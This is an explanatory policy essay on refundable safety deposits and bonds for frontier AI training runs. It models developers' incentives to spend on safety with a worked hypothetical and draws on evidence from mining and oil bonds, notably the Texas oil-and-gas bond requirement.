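# Refundable safety deposits and bonds for frontier AI training

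## What a refundable safety deposit is

A refundable safety deposit is money that an AI developer hands over before it begins a large training run. The developer gets the money back only if the model and the developer's handling of it meet safety conditions that a regulator set beforehand. In many places, governments already require mining and oil companies to post a similar bond before they open a site, to cover the cost of cleaning it up. The idea is much less developed for AI, and no government appears to run such a scheme.

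Suppose a developer plans a training run that will cost $2 billion. Before the run starts, it pays $500 million into an account held by a third party, such as a bank. The developer gets part of the money back when an independent evaluator (an outside body that tests a model or audits its developer) finds that the finished model meets the deposit's conditions. It gets more back later, once the model has been in use for some time and the developer has kept its promises about security and monitoring. If the model fails or the developer breaks a promise, the developer loses some or all of the $500 million. Later sections keep using this hypothetical case. The size of the deposit is invented, but the cost of the run is fairly realistic. Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the cost of producing a frontier system, one at or near the highest capability of the day, at hundreds of millions or billions of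 dollars.

Forfeiture is the loss of the money because the developer missed a safety condition. The refund test is the evidence and procedure used to decide whether the developer gets the deposit back. The carrying cost is what the developer loses by not being able to use the money in the meantime, even if it passes the test and recovers the full deposit. If the developer could have earned 10 per cent a year on its $500 million and the account pays 4 per cent, the carrying cost is $30 million a year.

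### The training run and its size

A large language model is trained in stages. The first and traditionally the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns from a broad body of data, mostly by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a text. Everything after that is post-training. This includes fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further for a narrower purpose or to change its behaviour, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training reinforces the better ones. A deposit scheme has to say which of these stages belong to "the run", since a developer can also spend heavily on improving last year's pretrained model.

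Training runs are usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they take. As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). A model with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs roughly 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) reported that the most advanced models were approaching 10²⁷ FLOP. It estimates that a model with half a trillion parameters uses about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to handle an average query, so a 10²⁷ FLOP training run takes as much arithmetic as more than a trillion of those queries.

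Lawmakers already use this number to set compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶. Compute thresholds suit a deposit because the money is due before the training run, when a developer can estimate FLOP but nobody can test the model yet. However, compute is only a loose measure of danger, and the total depends on what is counted. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) describes a "distillation loophole" in which a developer trains a new model with little compute on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model and leaves the teacher's training out of the total.

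### What safety money buys

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, compares the safety policies that twelve AI companies had published by the end of that year. The policies give a fair picture of what the money is spent on. All twelve include safeguards on deployed models and some oversight of the policy itself. Eleven cover the security of the model's weights, the learned parameters that would give a thief the whole model. Nine specify when or how often the company will test its models for dangerous capabilities. Only eight set conditions under which the company would halt development.

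Testing is more laborious than it may sound. A model can look harmless because the testers did not try hard enough, so seven of the policies state an intention to draw out its full capabilities. For biological weapons this can mean hiring biologists to write the questions, or running trials that measure how much the model helps novices. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) adds humbler items to the bill:

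- further training that makes the model refuse harmful requests or resist attempts to trick it,
- release to a few users first and to more as monitoring builds confidence,
- identity checks on customers who want access to the riskiest models,
- rewards for outsiders who report flaws,
- a significant share of staff and computing power reserved for safety.

Some of this concerns safety and some security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines safety as the system working without causing significant harm, by accident or through misuse, and security as protecting the system, its weights and its users' data from theft and tampering. The refund conditions would need to cover both, since someone could steal a well-behaved model and retrain it to cause harm.

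A developer's largest safety expense may well be pausing a training run, which never shows up in a safety budget. Stopping a $2 billion run for three months to fix a problem leaves expensive chips idle and lets competitors catch up.

### Why a developer may spend too little

Much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who are neither the developer's owners nor its customers. An essay in Noema argues that companies take more risks when others bear the consequences. Current American law leaves much of this harm uncompensated. Broadly, an AI developer is liable only if it neglected a well-established precaution and the victim can prove that the precaution would have prevented the harm. AI is a young field with few well-established precautions. Proof is also hard to obtain. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI companies are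 secretive about their testing and safety measures, which makes it difficult to check safety claims or establish liability.

The gap can arise even when the people at risk are paying customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a single provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms. The provider chooses how much safety training to do before it bargains with each firm over the price. A safer model saves the firms money, but the provider captures only part of that saving in its fees, so it may invest too little in safety. The analysis covers everyday errors such as toxic output or bad advice. It leaves out catastrophes, where the shortfall matters most, so it can't be used to estimate the shortfall there. The shortfall is probably worse for cyberattacks and epidemics, because the victims, unlike the provider's customers, have no way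 to offer to pay for more safety.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) repeats a common view in the field, that competitive pressure probably leads AI developers to underinvest in safety. Competition as such may not be the cause, though, because in Tsoy's model the competing firms that use the AI generally invest *more* in safety than would maximise their joint profit.

Time pressure works against safety, because a month of extra testing gives rivals a month to gain ground. Anthropic is one of the eight companies in METR's count with conditions for halting development. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause when its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A deposit required of every frontier developer would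 ease this pressure a little, because each would know that its rivals also had money at stake.

Finally, a company can owe more than it owns. A developer worth $50 billion whose model does $500 billion of damage can lose only its $50 billion, so it has no financial reason to consider the other $450 billion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay for all the harm it causes and so the threat of liability does not fully deter it. A law scholar writing in Lawfare proposes making the other frontier firms cover whatever the ruined one cannot pay, each in proportion to its riskiness. A deposit of $500 million would cover very little of the damage, but it can be used to penalize careless conduct before any damage occurs, because the developer has already handed over the money.

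### How a deposit differs from a fee, a tax, a fine, a licence and insurance

Three questions separate these instruments: when does the money change hands, who loses it, and what brings it back?

| Instrument | When does the developer pay? | Who loses the money? | What brings it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety deposit | Before the training run | The developer, if it misses a safety condition | Passing the refund test |
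| Fee | Before or during the activity | The developer, always | Nothing |
| Tax | During the activity or after it | The developer, always | Nothing |
| Fine | After a regulator or court finds a breach | The developer, as far as it can pay | A successful appeal |
| Licence | Only an application fee, if any | Nobody, though the developer can lose its permission | Nothing |
| Insurance | Premiums, before and during the cover | The developer loses the premiums, the insurer any payout | Nothing, as a rule |

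A $500 million fee and a $500 million refundable deposit require the same payment up front, but the developer never gets the fee back, whatever it does next. The fee can therefore affect the decision to train, but not the developer's conduct afterwards. For instance, the campaign group ControlAI suggests that AI companies fund their regulator through fees, as drug companies help to fund the US Food and Drug Administration. Those fees would pay for inspectors but would not reward a company for doing well in an inspection.

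A deposit is more similar to a fine. Ignoring interest, a developer that meets the conditions loses nothing under either rule, and one that fails them loses $500 million. Because a deposit has a carrying cost that a fine lacks, it is preferable mainly when regulators might miss a breach or fail to collect a fine. With a deposit, the money is already in the account if the developer goes bankrupt. A deposit can also shift the burden of proof. A regulator that wants to impose a fine must usually show a breach, whereas the rules of a deposit can require the developer to show that it met the conditions.

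A licence requires a developer to get permission before acting. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that a regulator issue a "Training Authorization" before a run may begin. The authorization would specify the details of the model, the timeline, the computing power and the data centres, and the regulator would grant it after verifying the developer's safety and security measures. The United States has since come close to licensing releases without a statute. In June 2026 the Trump administration in effect limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models, and it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes this as a de facto licensing scheme. A compulsory deposit also involves at least a limited form of licensing, because someone must be able to stop a run when the developer has not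 paid.

With insurance, the insurer pays for a disaster. The risk affects the developer through its premium, which is only as accurate as the insurer's estimate of that risk. A catastrophe bond works similarly, but with investors in the insurer's place. They lose their principal if a defined disaster occurs and earn a high yield if it does not. A surety bond is closer to a deposit. A third party promises to pay the regulator if the developer fails to meet its obligations, and the developer must then repay the third party, so the developer ultimately bears the loss if it is still solvent.

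### How far the idea has come for AI

There appears to be no fully worked-out proposal for a deposit on training runs. The closest match is a short passage on other economic instruments in a paper by Bornstein and Bedi, which is mainly about tradable allowances for the energy that AI models use once they are in service. They suggest that AI companies could pay a deposit and get it back with interest after a set period if the model has not caused any safety issues. They also mention, without explaining it, a variant in which the company receives a loan for developing the model. They do not say how large the deposit should be, how long the period should last, what counts as a safety issue or who decides.

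The environmental version of the proposal is more definite. Before training begins, a company would pay a deposit in proportion to the energy it expects to use. It would recover part of the deposit by showing that it trained the model more efficiently or that the model runs efficiently. A meter can record energy use, but safety is harder to prove. The proposal is modelled on the deposit on drinks bottles, which in Michigan brought a return rate of 95 per cent after one year. A customer earns that refund by handing over the bottle, whereas a developer has no comparable object to show that its model is safe. A year without a known accident may mean that the model is safe, that nobody has noticed the harm, or that the developer was lucky.

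Other proposals each contain one part of a deposit scheme. An unfinished note by Breslav (2023) sketches a bounty for outside evaluators who find faults in a model before its release. The developer would pay for the evaluation, and the bounty would be proportional to the cost of training, which ties the sum at stake to the size of the run. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could make a minimum amount of catastrophe bond coverage a condition of a licence. The licence would then depend on money at risk, but the principal would belong to investors. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes forfeiture for AI agents that trade on their own account. They would deposit computing resources and lose them if they broke a contract or failed a later audit. The agent would bear the loss, rather than the company that trained it, and the paper leaves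 the detailed mechanism to future work.

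## How a deposit changes what a developer spends on safety

None of these proposals estimates how much a deposit would improve safety. The economics of accidents offers a way to estimate this, by treating safety as something a company buys and working out when the company would stop buying more.

### The developer's choice

Return to the developer with $500 million on deposit for a $2 billion training run. It already does some safety work for its own reasons, such as keeping customers and avoiding lawsuits. Suppose that this work alone leaves a 20 per cent chance that the run fails the deposit's safety conditions. Because of the deposit, the developer may spend an extra amount s. It chooses s to make this total as small as possible:

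s + q · p(s) · D + K

Here D is the deposit, K is the carrying cost, and p(s) is the chance that the run fails its conditions after the developer has spent s on safety. The chance that a failure leads to forfeiture is q, because an evaluator may miss a failure or be unable to establish it. The product q · p(s) · D is the expected forfeiture, the average amount the developer would lose per run if it repeated the run many times.

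A developer gains from spending another dollar on safety as long as it cuts the expected forfeiture by more than a dollar. Safety work usually has diminishing returns, so the developer keeps spending until one more dollar would save exactly one dollar. That point satisfies −q · p′(s) · D = 1, where p′(s) is the rate at which the chance of failure changes as spending rises. If even the first extra dollar would save less than a dollar, the developer spends nothing extra.

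Shavell (1986) derives the same rule for accidents in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, with the harm to victims in place of q · D. In his model, the efficient level of care minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. A deposit therefore leads to efficient spending only if q · D equals the average harm from a failed run.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of failure is p(s) = 0.2 · e^(−s/50), where s is extra safety spending in millions of dollars. Every additional $35 million or so then halves the chance of failure. If the deposit is $500 million and the evaluator catches every failure (q = 1), the first dollar spent reduces expected forfeiture by two dollars. The reduction falls to one dollar per dollar spent at s = 50 · ln 2, or about $35 million, and beyond that point further spending saves the developer less in expected forfeiture than it costs. Spending $35 million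 cuts the chance of failure from 20 to 10 per cent and expected forfeiture from $100 million to $50 million.

Now suppose the evaluator catches only half of the failures. The first extra dollar spent on safety then saves the developer only one dollar, so the developer gains nothing by spending it, and the deposit no longer increases safety spending at all.

| Deposit ($m) | Chance that a failure leads to forfeiture | Extra safety spending ($m) | Chance that the run fails | Carrying cost ($m) |
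|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 0 | 20% | 20 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0 | 20% | 40 |
| 500 | 1 | 35 | 10% | 40 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 35 | 10% | 80 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 69 | 5% | 80 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 104 | 2.5% | 160 |

On this curve, a deposit doesn't increase safety spending until q · D exceeds $250 million. Beyond that point, each doubling of the deposit adds $35 million in safety spending but also doubles the carrying cost. A regulator can get the same increase in safety spending by doubling q instead, without tying up more of the developer's money.

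The results depend heavily on how well safety spending works, which nobody has measured for a frontier model. If it were five times as effective as assumed, a $500 million deposit with perfect detection would lead the developer to spend only $23 million, but the chance of failure would fall to 2 per cent. If it were half as effective, the same deposit would lead to no extra spending. A deposit is therefore most useful where developers neglect cheap and effective precautions.

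### Costs that buy no safety

The carrying cost of $40 million assumes that the account holds the $500 million for two years. The developer's cost of capital, the return its investors and lenders expect, is 8 per cent a year, and the account pays 4 per cent interest. The difference of 4 percentage points costs the developer $20 million a year.

The developer bears this carrying cost whether it spends $35 million on safety or nothing, so it doesn't affect that choice. It can affect whether the developer trains the model at all. A carrying cost of $40 million is 2 per cent of the price of a $2 billion run, which would rarely stop a rich company but might stop one that had to borrow the deposit at a high rate. The carrying cost gives a developer a reason to spend on safety only if safer developers get their deposits back sooner. With these figures, getting the deposit back a year earlier saves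 $20 million.

Mistaken forfeitures do more damage, because they also weaken the incentive to spend on safety. Let f be the chance that a developer loses the deposit on a run that meets the conditions. Meeting the conditions then lowers the chance of forfeiture from q to f, so the incentive depends on (q − f) · D. If the evaluator catches every failure but also fails one good run in ten, the developer spends $29 million instead of $35 million. Its expected forfeiture doubles to $100 million, of which $44 million comes from mistakes. If good and bad runs lead to forfeiture equally often, the deposit gives the developer no reason to spend anything on safety.

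The developer can also protect its money in a less welcome way, by lowering q, the chance of getting caught. Halving q saves exactly as much as halving the chance of failure. If the developer could halve q by spending $20 million on lawyers, secrecy and training the model to pass known tests, it would prefer that to $35 million of real safety work.

### What a deposit adds to an equal fine

Suppose a law replaced the deposit with a $500 million fine for the same failures. If courts ruled quickly, a solvent developer would minimise s + q · p(s) · 500, which is its total under the deposit minus the carrying cost. It would still spend $35 million on safety, and it would save the $40 million carrying cost. A deposit adds very little for such a company, and a legislature that can count on fines being prompt and collectable should probably use them instead.

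Sometimes, though, the developer is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the fine. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on running it safely. A potential injurer with low enough assets takes no care at all.

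In the training example, also, a developer that expects to have only $200 million left when the fine is due will treat it as a $200 million fine. That is below the $250 million at which extra safety spending starts to pay, so the fine has no effect. A deposit of $500 million still leads the developer to spend $35 million on safety.

A deposit does nothing about failures that nobody notices, because a developer that escapes detection gets its deposit back with interest. In the deposit formula, a higher chance of escaping detection means a lower q. Legal scholars have often conflated escaping detection with being unable to pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that the terms "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof injurer" have been used as synonyms, and they propose separating the two problems.

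Inability to pay a fine is more likely to be a problem for a small company that has borrowed heavily for one training run, or for a subsidiary that owns little. A $500 million fine is only 1% of the value of a developer worth $50 billion, but that value may consist mostly of expected profits, which could disappear after the failure that led to the fine.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, studies a rule that people may engage in a dangerous activity only if they own at least a certain amount, which is the closest thing to a deposit in this literature. The rule keeps out the poorest participants, who would take the least care. It does not make anyone else more careful, because those who remain have no more at stake than before. The best requirement is lower than the possible harm, since a stricter one would exclude too many people whose activity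 is worth its risks.

A deposit has the same effect on entry, because a developer that cannot raise $500 million cannot train. But it can also change how the remaining developers behave, because they can forfeit it even if they harm no one. Shavell notes that firms can sometimes shield their assets from liability. Money in a third party's account is much harder to shield. Shavell also notes that firms can raise capital, which makes a high requirement less harmful for them than for individuals. Environmental law offers some encouragement. In *Financial responsibility for environmental obligations*, Boyd (2002) concluded that American rules requiring potential polluters to show they can pay significantly improve deterrence.

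Delay also weakens a fine. At a discount rate of 8 per cent a year, a $500 million fine that comes five years later than a refund decision would is equivalent to an immediate fine of about $340 million at the time of that decision. The developer would then spend $15 million on extra safety instead of $35 million. With a ten-year delay, it would spend nothing extra. A court could offset the delay by adding interest at the developer's cost of capital, but that only helps if the developer still exists when the case ends.

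The burden of proof could matter more than either, because many AI failures will leave ambiguous evidence. If a regulator seeking a fine can prove only half of them, the probability that the developer pays after a failure (q) is 0.5, and the fine prompts no extra spending. If a deposit puts the burden on the developer instead, unresolved cases end in forfeiture and q rises to 1.

Some developers that met the conditions will also be unable to prove it. If that happens to one compliant run in ten, the result is the case above, with $29 million of extra safety spending and $44 million of mistaken forfeitures. If it happens to four in ten, the developer spends only $9 million extra on safety and expects to forfeit $250 million. Many developers would reasonably decide not to train on those terms, so reversing the burden of proof helps only if the refund test is fairly reliable. A legislature could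 also reverse the burden for fines, although companies would probably fight that harder in court.

A deposit might also have a psychological advantage. People often take more trouble to avoid losing money they think of as theirs than to gain the same amount, which psychologists call loss aversion. If managers treated every forfeited dollar as a loss of $1.50, the developer would spend $55 million on extra safety, and the chance of failure would fall below 7 per cent. However, a fine is also a loss, so the deposit has an advantage only if managers mind losing money already paid more than they mind receiving a bill. They may mind it less if they wrote the money off when they paid it. Evidence about individuals and small sums is also a poor guide to how a company with a finance department behaves. A regulator would therefore be unwise to set a smaller deposit and rely on loss aversion to compensate.

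### When the harm is far larger than the deposit

The developer bases its safety spending on the deposit it could lose, which can be much smaller than the expected harm to the public. Suppose a failed run has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, so its expected harm is $5 billion. On the same invented curve, efficient safety spending would be about $150 million, which would reduce the chance of a failed run to 1 per cent. With the $500 million deposit, the developer would spend less than a quarter of the efficient amount.

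A $5 billion deposit would close the gap if the evaluator caught every failure. But it would be two and a half times the cost of the training run, and tying up the money for two years would cost the developer $400 million. Only the few companies that could raise the deposit would be able to train frontier models.

The threat of losing a deposit does not add to deterrence if a disaster would bankrupt the developer, because its owners would lose everything with or without a deposit. Forfeiture would also be meaningless if a disaster destroyed the courts or the regulator. A deposit can reduce the chance of such disasters only by penalising faults that an evaluator finds beforehand. Shavell suggests criminal liability as another remedy for people who would not take enough care if they stood to lose only their assets, though he notes that criminal sanctions are costly to impose.

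### Refunding for conduct instead of results

Under the scheme described so far, a developer loses its deposit if the training run turns out badly. Safety spending makes that less likely but never rules it out. The regulator could instead return the deposit to any developer that carried out a specified list of precautions.

Shavell's comparison of two liability rules suggests why this could work much better. Under strict liability, injurers pay whenever they cause an accident, while under negligence they pay only if they took less than the required care. He finds that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence, because taking proper care frees the injurer from liability, whereas under strict liability it only makes liability less likely. Under negligence, injurers therefore start to take efficient care at a level of assets below the harm they might cause.

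Suppose the regulator's list consists of exactly the $150 million of precautions that would be efficient in the disaster example. A developer that ignores the list saves $150 million. If the evaluator catches only half of such violations, the developer loses $250 million on average, so it complies. It would comply whenever q, the probability of detection, is above 0.3. When the refund depended on results, the same deposit and rate of detection produced no extra spending.

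However, the regulator has to know which precautions belong on the list. Shavell observes that the value of safety regulation in general depends on the authority's ability to devise the right rules. This is a serious limitation in AI, where there are few well-established precautions. A developer judged only on its conduct also has no financial reason to fix a danger that isn't on the list. It seems sensible to combine conditions on conduct, for precautions that evaluators understand, with conditions on results, for dangers they can test for but do not yet know how to prevent.

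Tsoy's model of a provider that sells AI access to competing firms shows what such rules might do once in force. The provider does safety training first, and each firm can then do more with its own data before competing for customers. More safety data lowers the chance of an accident, with diminishing returns. Tsoy assumes that the firms are alike and that access to the AI does not let one drive the others out. In the main version only the firms pay for accidents, but Tsoy finds that making the provider liable leads to a similar analysis.

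He finds that audits requiring a minimum level of safety training from the provider never reduce total safety investment, but they may not increase it. When the provider does more, the firms do less, and the total stays the same until the provider alone exceeds the level the firms were aiming for. But a minimum standard for the finished product raises the total whenever it is stricter than the market level, and the provider invests at least as much as before. If either rule is too strict, the AI may become unprofitable to offer or use.

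In Tsoy's model, larger fines for accidents also raise safety investment, but they reduce profits. Subsidies raise safety investment and profits, but somebody has to fund them. They work best when they go to whoever does the additional safety work, which means the firms if they invest in safety themselves and the provider otherwise. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues (2025), weak regulation could reduce safety. Tsoy does not find this, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of safety costs, competition and bargaining.

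These results may not carry over to a deposit, for two reasons. The model assumes perfect enforcement, with fines large enough that everyone obeys, while a deposit is meant to bring enforcement closer to that ideal. The model also covers only everyday errors, which a developer's customers can partly correct. Customers can do much less about stolen weights or an AI's help with weapons, so a developer's extra spending on those dangers is less likely to displace customers' own spending.

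### When being first is worth more than the deposit

Safety work takes time as well as money, so it can lower a developer's chance of being first to reach a new capability. With perfect detection, the $35 million of extra safety work reduced the developer's expected forfeiture by $50 million, a net gain of about $15 million. But if being first is worth $20 billion and the work lowers the developer's chance of being first by a tenth of a percentage point, the delay costs $20 million on average, which is more than that gain.

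Raising the penalty for a shared disaster may not stop developers from racing. In the race model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players in some circumstances, called the "suicide region", rush to deploy even though the expected outcome, allowing for risk, is negative. According to *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), this happens because a disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so the expected harm cancels out when a player compares leading with following. The point at which a player starts to race therefore does not depend on how bad the disaster would be.

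A forfeited deposit hurts only the developer that failed, so it does not cancel out in this way. It is a small version of one of the two remedies in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which is to make the party that deploys an unsafe system bear more of the cost. The other is to share the winner's prize, for example through a clause that commits the winner to give away part of an enormous profit. The two are complementary, because one raises the cost of unsafe deployment and the other lowers the value of winning. If the prize is $20 billion and the deposit $500 million, sharing a twentieth of the prize would reduce the value of winning by $1 billion, twice the deposit.

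In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid better. The maximum private risk of the unsafe option was 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, depending on the group. Participants in every group often chose unsafe development, including the 138 people who faced the highest risk. This suggests that a large personal penalty may still leave plenty of risk-taking when speed is rewarded. However, the participants were volunteers in a simplified game, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how often a company's board would take such risks.

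Racing also complicates the earlier conclusion that the carrying cost does not affect safety. If the deposit is proportional to computing power, its carrying cost makes each unit of computing slightly more expensive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines how such a price rise affects competitors that divide their computing between performance and safety. The price rise increases safety only if θ > α/β, where α measures how strongly safety responds to more computing, β measures how strongly performance does, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. If α and β are equal, θ must exceed 1. When the condition holds, more expensive computing restrains performance enough to make safety easier to achieve. Otherwise, it mostly reduces the amount of safety competitors can afford. A 2 per cent increase in the cost of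 a run would have a small effect in either direction.

Charging careful developers a smaller deposit could reduce safety, because the discount resembles a subsidy for one competitor. Using the same model, Jensen and colleagues find that a moderate subsidy for a somewhat more cautious developer often makes the outcome less safe, because its rivals cut corners to keep up. A subsidy large enough to put one developer far ahead makes everyone safer, since the leader no longer has to hurry. They solved the model numerically for selected values, and it does not allow competitors to enter or leave the race. Still, the results are a reason to set the same terms for all frontier developers until there is better evidence.

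Developers would pay the deposit before training, so it would also reveal who was about to start a large run. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises Fudenberg and Koh's (2026) finding that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to sustain a slower pace. A public register of deposits might reduce this problem, but it could also alarm a company that discovered it was behind.

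A deposit requires an authority that can make competitors pay it. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* objects to liability and similar remedies because no world government exists to enforce them, and it proposes a voluntary scheme funded from the gains of the race. A national deposit can reduce competitive pressure among developers that one government can stop from training, but they still face foreign rivals that pay no deposit and don't wait for the test.

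## What bonds have done in mining, oil and gas

Mining and oil bonds provide the longest record of governments making companies put money at risk before they start work. The theory behind them began with the deposit on drinks bottles.

### From bottle deposits to environmental bonds

A government has to catch people littering bottles before it can fine them, whereas a deposit system requires customers to prove that they didn't litter. The economist Peter Bohm worked out the general theory in *Deposit-Refund Systems* (1981). A refundable deposit is equivalent to a tax on possible harm combined with a subsidy for avoiding it.

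Around 1970, the economists Robert Solow and Edwin Mills separately proposed similar charges on materials. The user would pay the social cost of disposing of the material in the most harmful way, and would get a refund for disposing of it less harmfully. Setting the charge requires knowing that cost. Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, asked what to do when nobody knows it, because the activity is new and there are no past accidents from which to calculate a probability.

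Perrings proposed splitting the bond in two. For the familiar parts of a project, the company posts the expected damage. For the new parts, it posts the "focus loss", roughly the worst outcome that the regulator finds believable, counted in full rather than multiplied by a probability. Perrings suggests that the Chernobyl meltdown may not have changed the odds of an accident at similar plants, but it greatly changed how believable people found one. A bond based on such judgements could therefore rise sharply after a widely reported scare.

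The regulator revises the bond as research comes in, which gives the company a reason to investigate its own risks. In Perrings's simplest case, the company keeps spending on research until one more dollar would save it only a dollar a year in the cost of the bond. That point is −r · h′(R) = 1, where R is its research spending, h(R) is the bond it then expects, and r is the yearly cost of tying up a dollar. For the AI developer with $500 million on deposit, r is 0.04, so a dollar of research has to cut the deposit by $25 to pay for itself within a year. A $10 million study would pay for itself if it led the regulator to cut the deposit by $125 million for two years.

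The bond also affects when a project starts. If the bond costs more than the project's expected profit, the company waits and does more research, or gives up. Perrings saw this as an advantage because it lets a regulator delay a worrying project without banning it.

Costanza and Perrings, in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (1990), turned the idea into a general scheme, the environmental assurance bond. A company posts a bond equal to the largest damage that experts currently think possible. It gets the money back in stages as it shows that the damage has not happened or will be smaller than feared, and the bond covers any harm. They proposed this as an alternative to regulation that they thought led to legal confrontation, obfuscation and government intrusion into firms' inner workings.

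This is the closest thing in environmental economics to a deposit on a new kind of AI model, but the sums become absurdly large at that scale. In the earlier disaster example, a bond covering the worst plausible loss in full would be $500 billion, a hundred times the expected harm from a failed run. Carrying it would cost $20 billion a year, ten times the price of the training run. The bond would effectively ban the run until research ruled out the disaster.

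### What the critics said

Employers have sometimes asked workers to post bonds that they forfeit for bad work, and labour economists have studied why this is rare. *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) applied the lessons of that research to pollution, and raised the problems of moral hazard, liquidity and legal restrictions on contracts.

Bonds create moral hazard because whoever keeps a forfeited bond has a reason to find fault. An employer might accuse an honest worker of shirking, and a regulator short of funds might be too quick to declare a breach. Perrings's scheme makes this worse because the interest on the bond pays for public research, so an agency would gain from keeping the bond high, though he allows for a separate body to arbitrate over its size. A legislature could go further by having a third party hold the money and sending forfeited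 deposits to the treasury.

A capable company may be unable to raise the cash for a deposit. A surety bond can help, but a surety that doubts the company will ask for collateral, so the companies that most need a bond may find it hardest to get one. Courts in many countries are also reluctant to enforce a contractual penalty much larger than the damage from the breach. A deposit required by statute should be less open to that objection than one based on a private contract.

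Perrings himself pointed to a fourth difficulty, which is that research a company pays for tends to understate the harm, because a reassuring result makes the bond smaller. The same would be true of AI evaluations if the developer chose and paid its own evaluators.

### The Texas experiment

Texas provides the best evidence of what happens when a government introduces bonds. In June 2001, its legislature passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to have a bond or a similar guarantee. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used the law to measure how much companies had relied on bankruptcy to avoid cleanup costs.

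Texas phased in the bond requirement over a year, so Boomhower could compare companies that already had to hold a bond with similar ones that did not yet, while both faced the same oil price. Producers renew their operating licences each year in a month assigned by the state regulator. The requirement began in March 2002, but each company had to comply only at its next renewal. Companies could not choose their month, and Boomhower's online appendix reports no meaningful difference in size between those assigned to different months.

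Four-fifths of these companies had revenue of less than about $1 million a year, while the largest took in more than $2 billion. The table covers companies that were already producing before 1997 and shows the share that left the industry each year, with years running from March to February.

| Size of company | Left in the year before the requirement | Left in the year it took effect | Left in the year after |
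|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

After adjusting for oil prices and the time of year, Boomhower puts the effect at 5 to 7 percentage points across all companies. A separate comparison with Louisiana, which did not change its rules at that time, gives 7.5 points. The low figures for the following year suggest that some of the companies that left would have done so soon anyway.

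Their wells mostly stayed in production. In the year the requirement took effect, 15.6 per cent of the leases held by the smallest three-fifths of companies passed to an unrelated operator, compared with 9.0 per cent in neighbouring years. For these companies' most productive leases, the rate rose from 3.9 to 12.8 per cent. Sales were concentrated in the month of a company's renewal date and the two months before it. According to Boomhower, most of the production that small companies gave up went to larger ones with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and he thinks much of it may have cost society more than it was worth.

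The state also inherited far fewer orphan wells, which are wells that a company leaves unplugged when it goes out of business. Companies leaving the industry orphaned about 16 wells a month before the requirement and about three a month afterwards. When companies are weighted by the number of leases they held, orphan wells per lease fell by 65 per cent. Boomhower roughly estimates the damage from each orphan well at $120,000, nearly all of it from the risk to groundwater. At that figure, 13 fewer orphan wells a month would prevent about $19 million in damage a year, although he warns that the estimate depends on many strong assumptions.

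Companies also seem to have taken more care while operating. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23 per cent, and blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69 per cent relative to the amount of drilling. These results are less certain than those on exits because they come mainly from comparing the years before and after the law. The drop in blowouts shrinks to 51 per cent when Boomhower uses Louisiana as a comparison. He also checked every other rule that the Texas regulator changed in 2001 and 2002, and found that the changes were mostly procedural and unlikely to explain the improvement.

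*Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, describes a noticeable drop in violations among small drillers and no meaningful shift among large ones. The earlier calculation of a developer's safety spending would predict this, since a bond gives a company no new reason to take care if it can already pay for its mistakes. Frontier developers are very large compared with most Texan drillers, but the effect of a bond depends on a company's wealth relative to the harm it could do. A developer worth $50 billion could pay for the harm from its model's bad advice, but it would be in the position of a very small driller if its model helped to start an epidemic, because the damage could far exceed its wealth.

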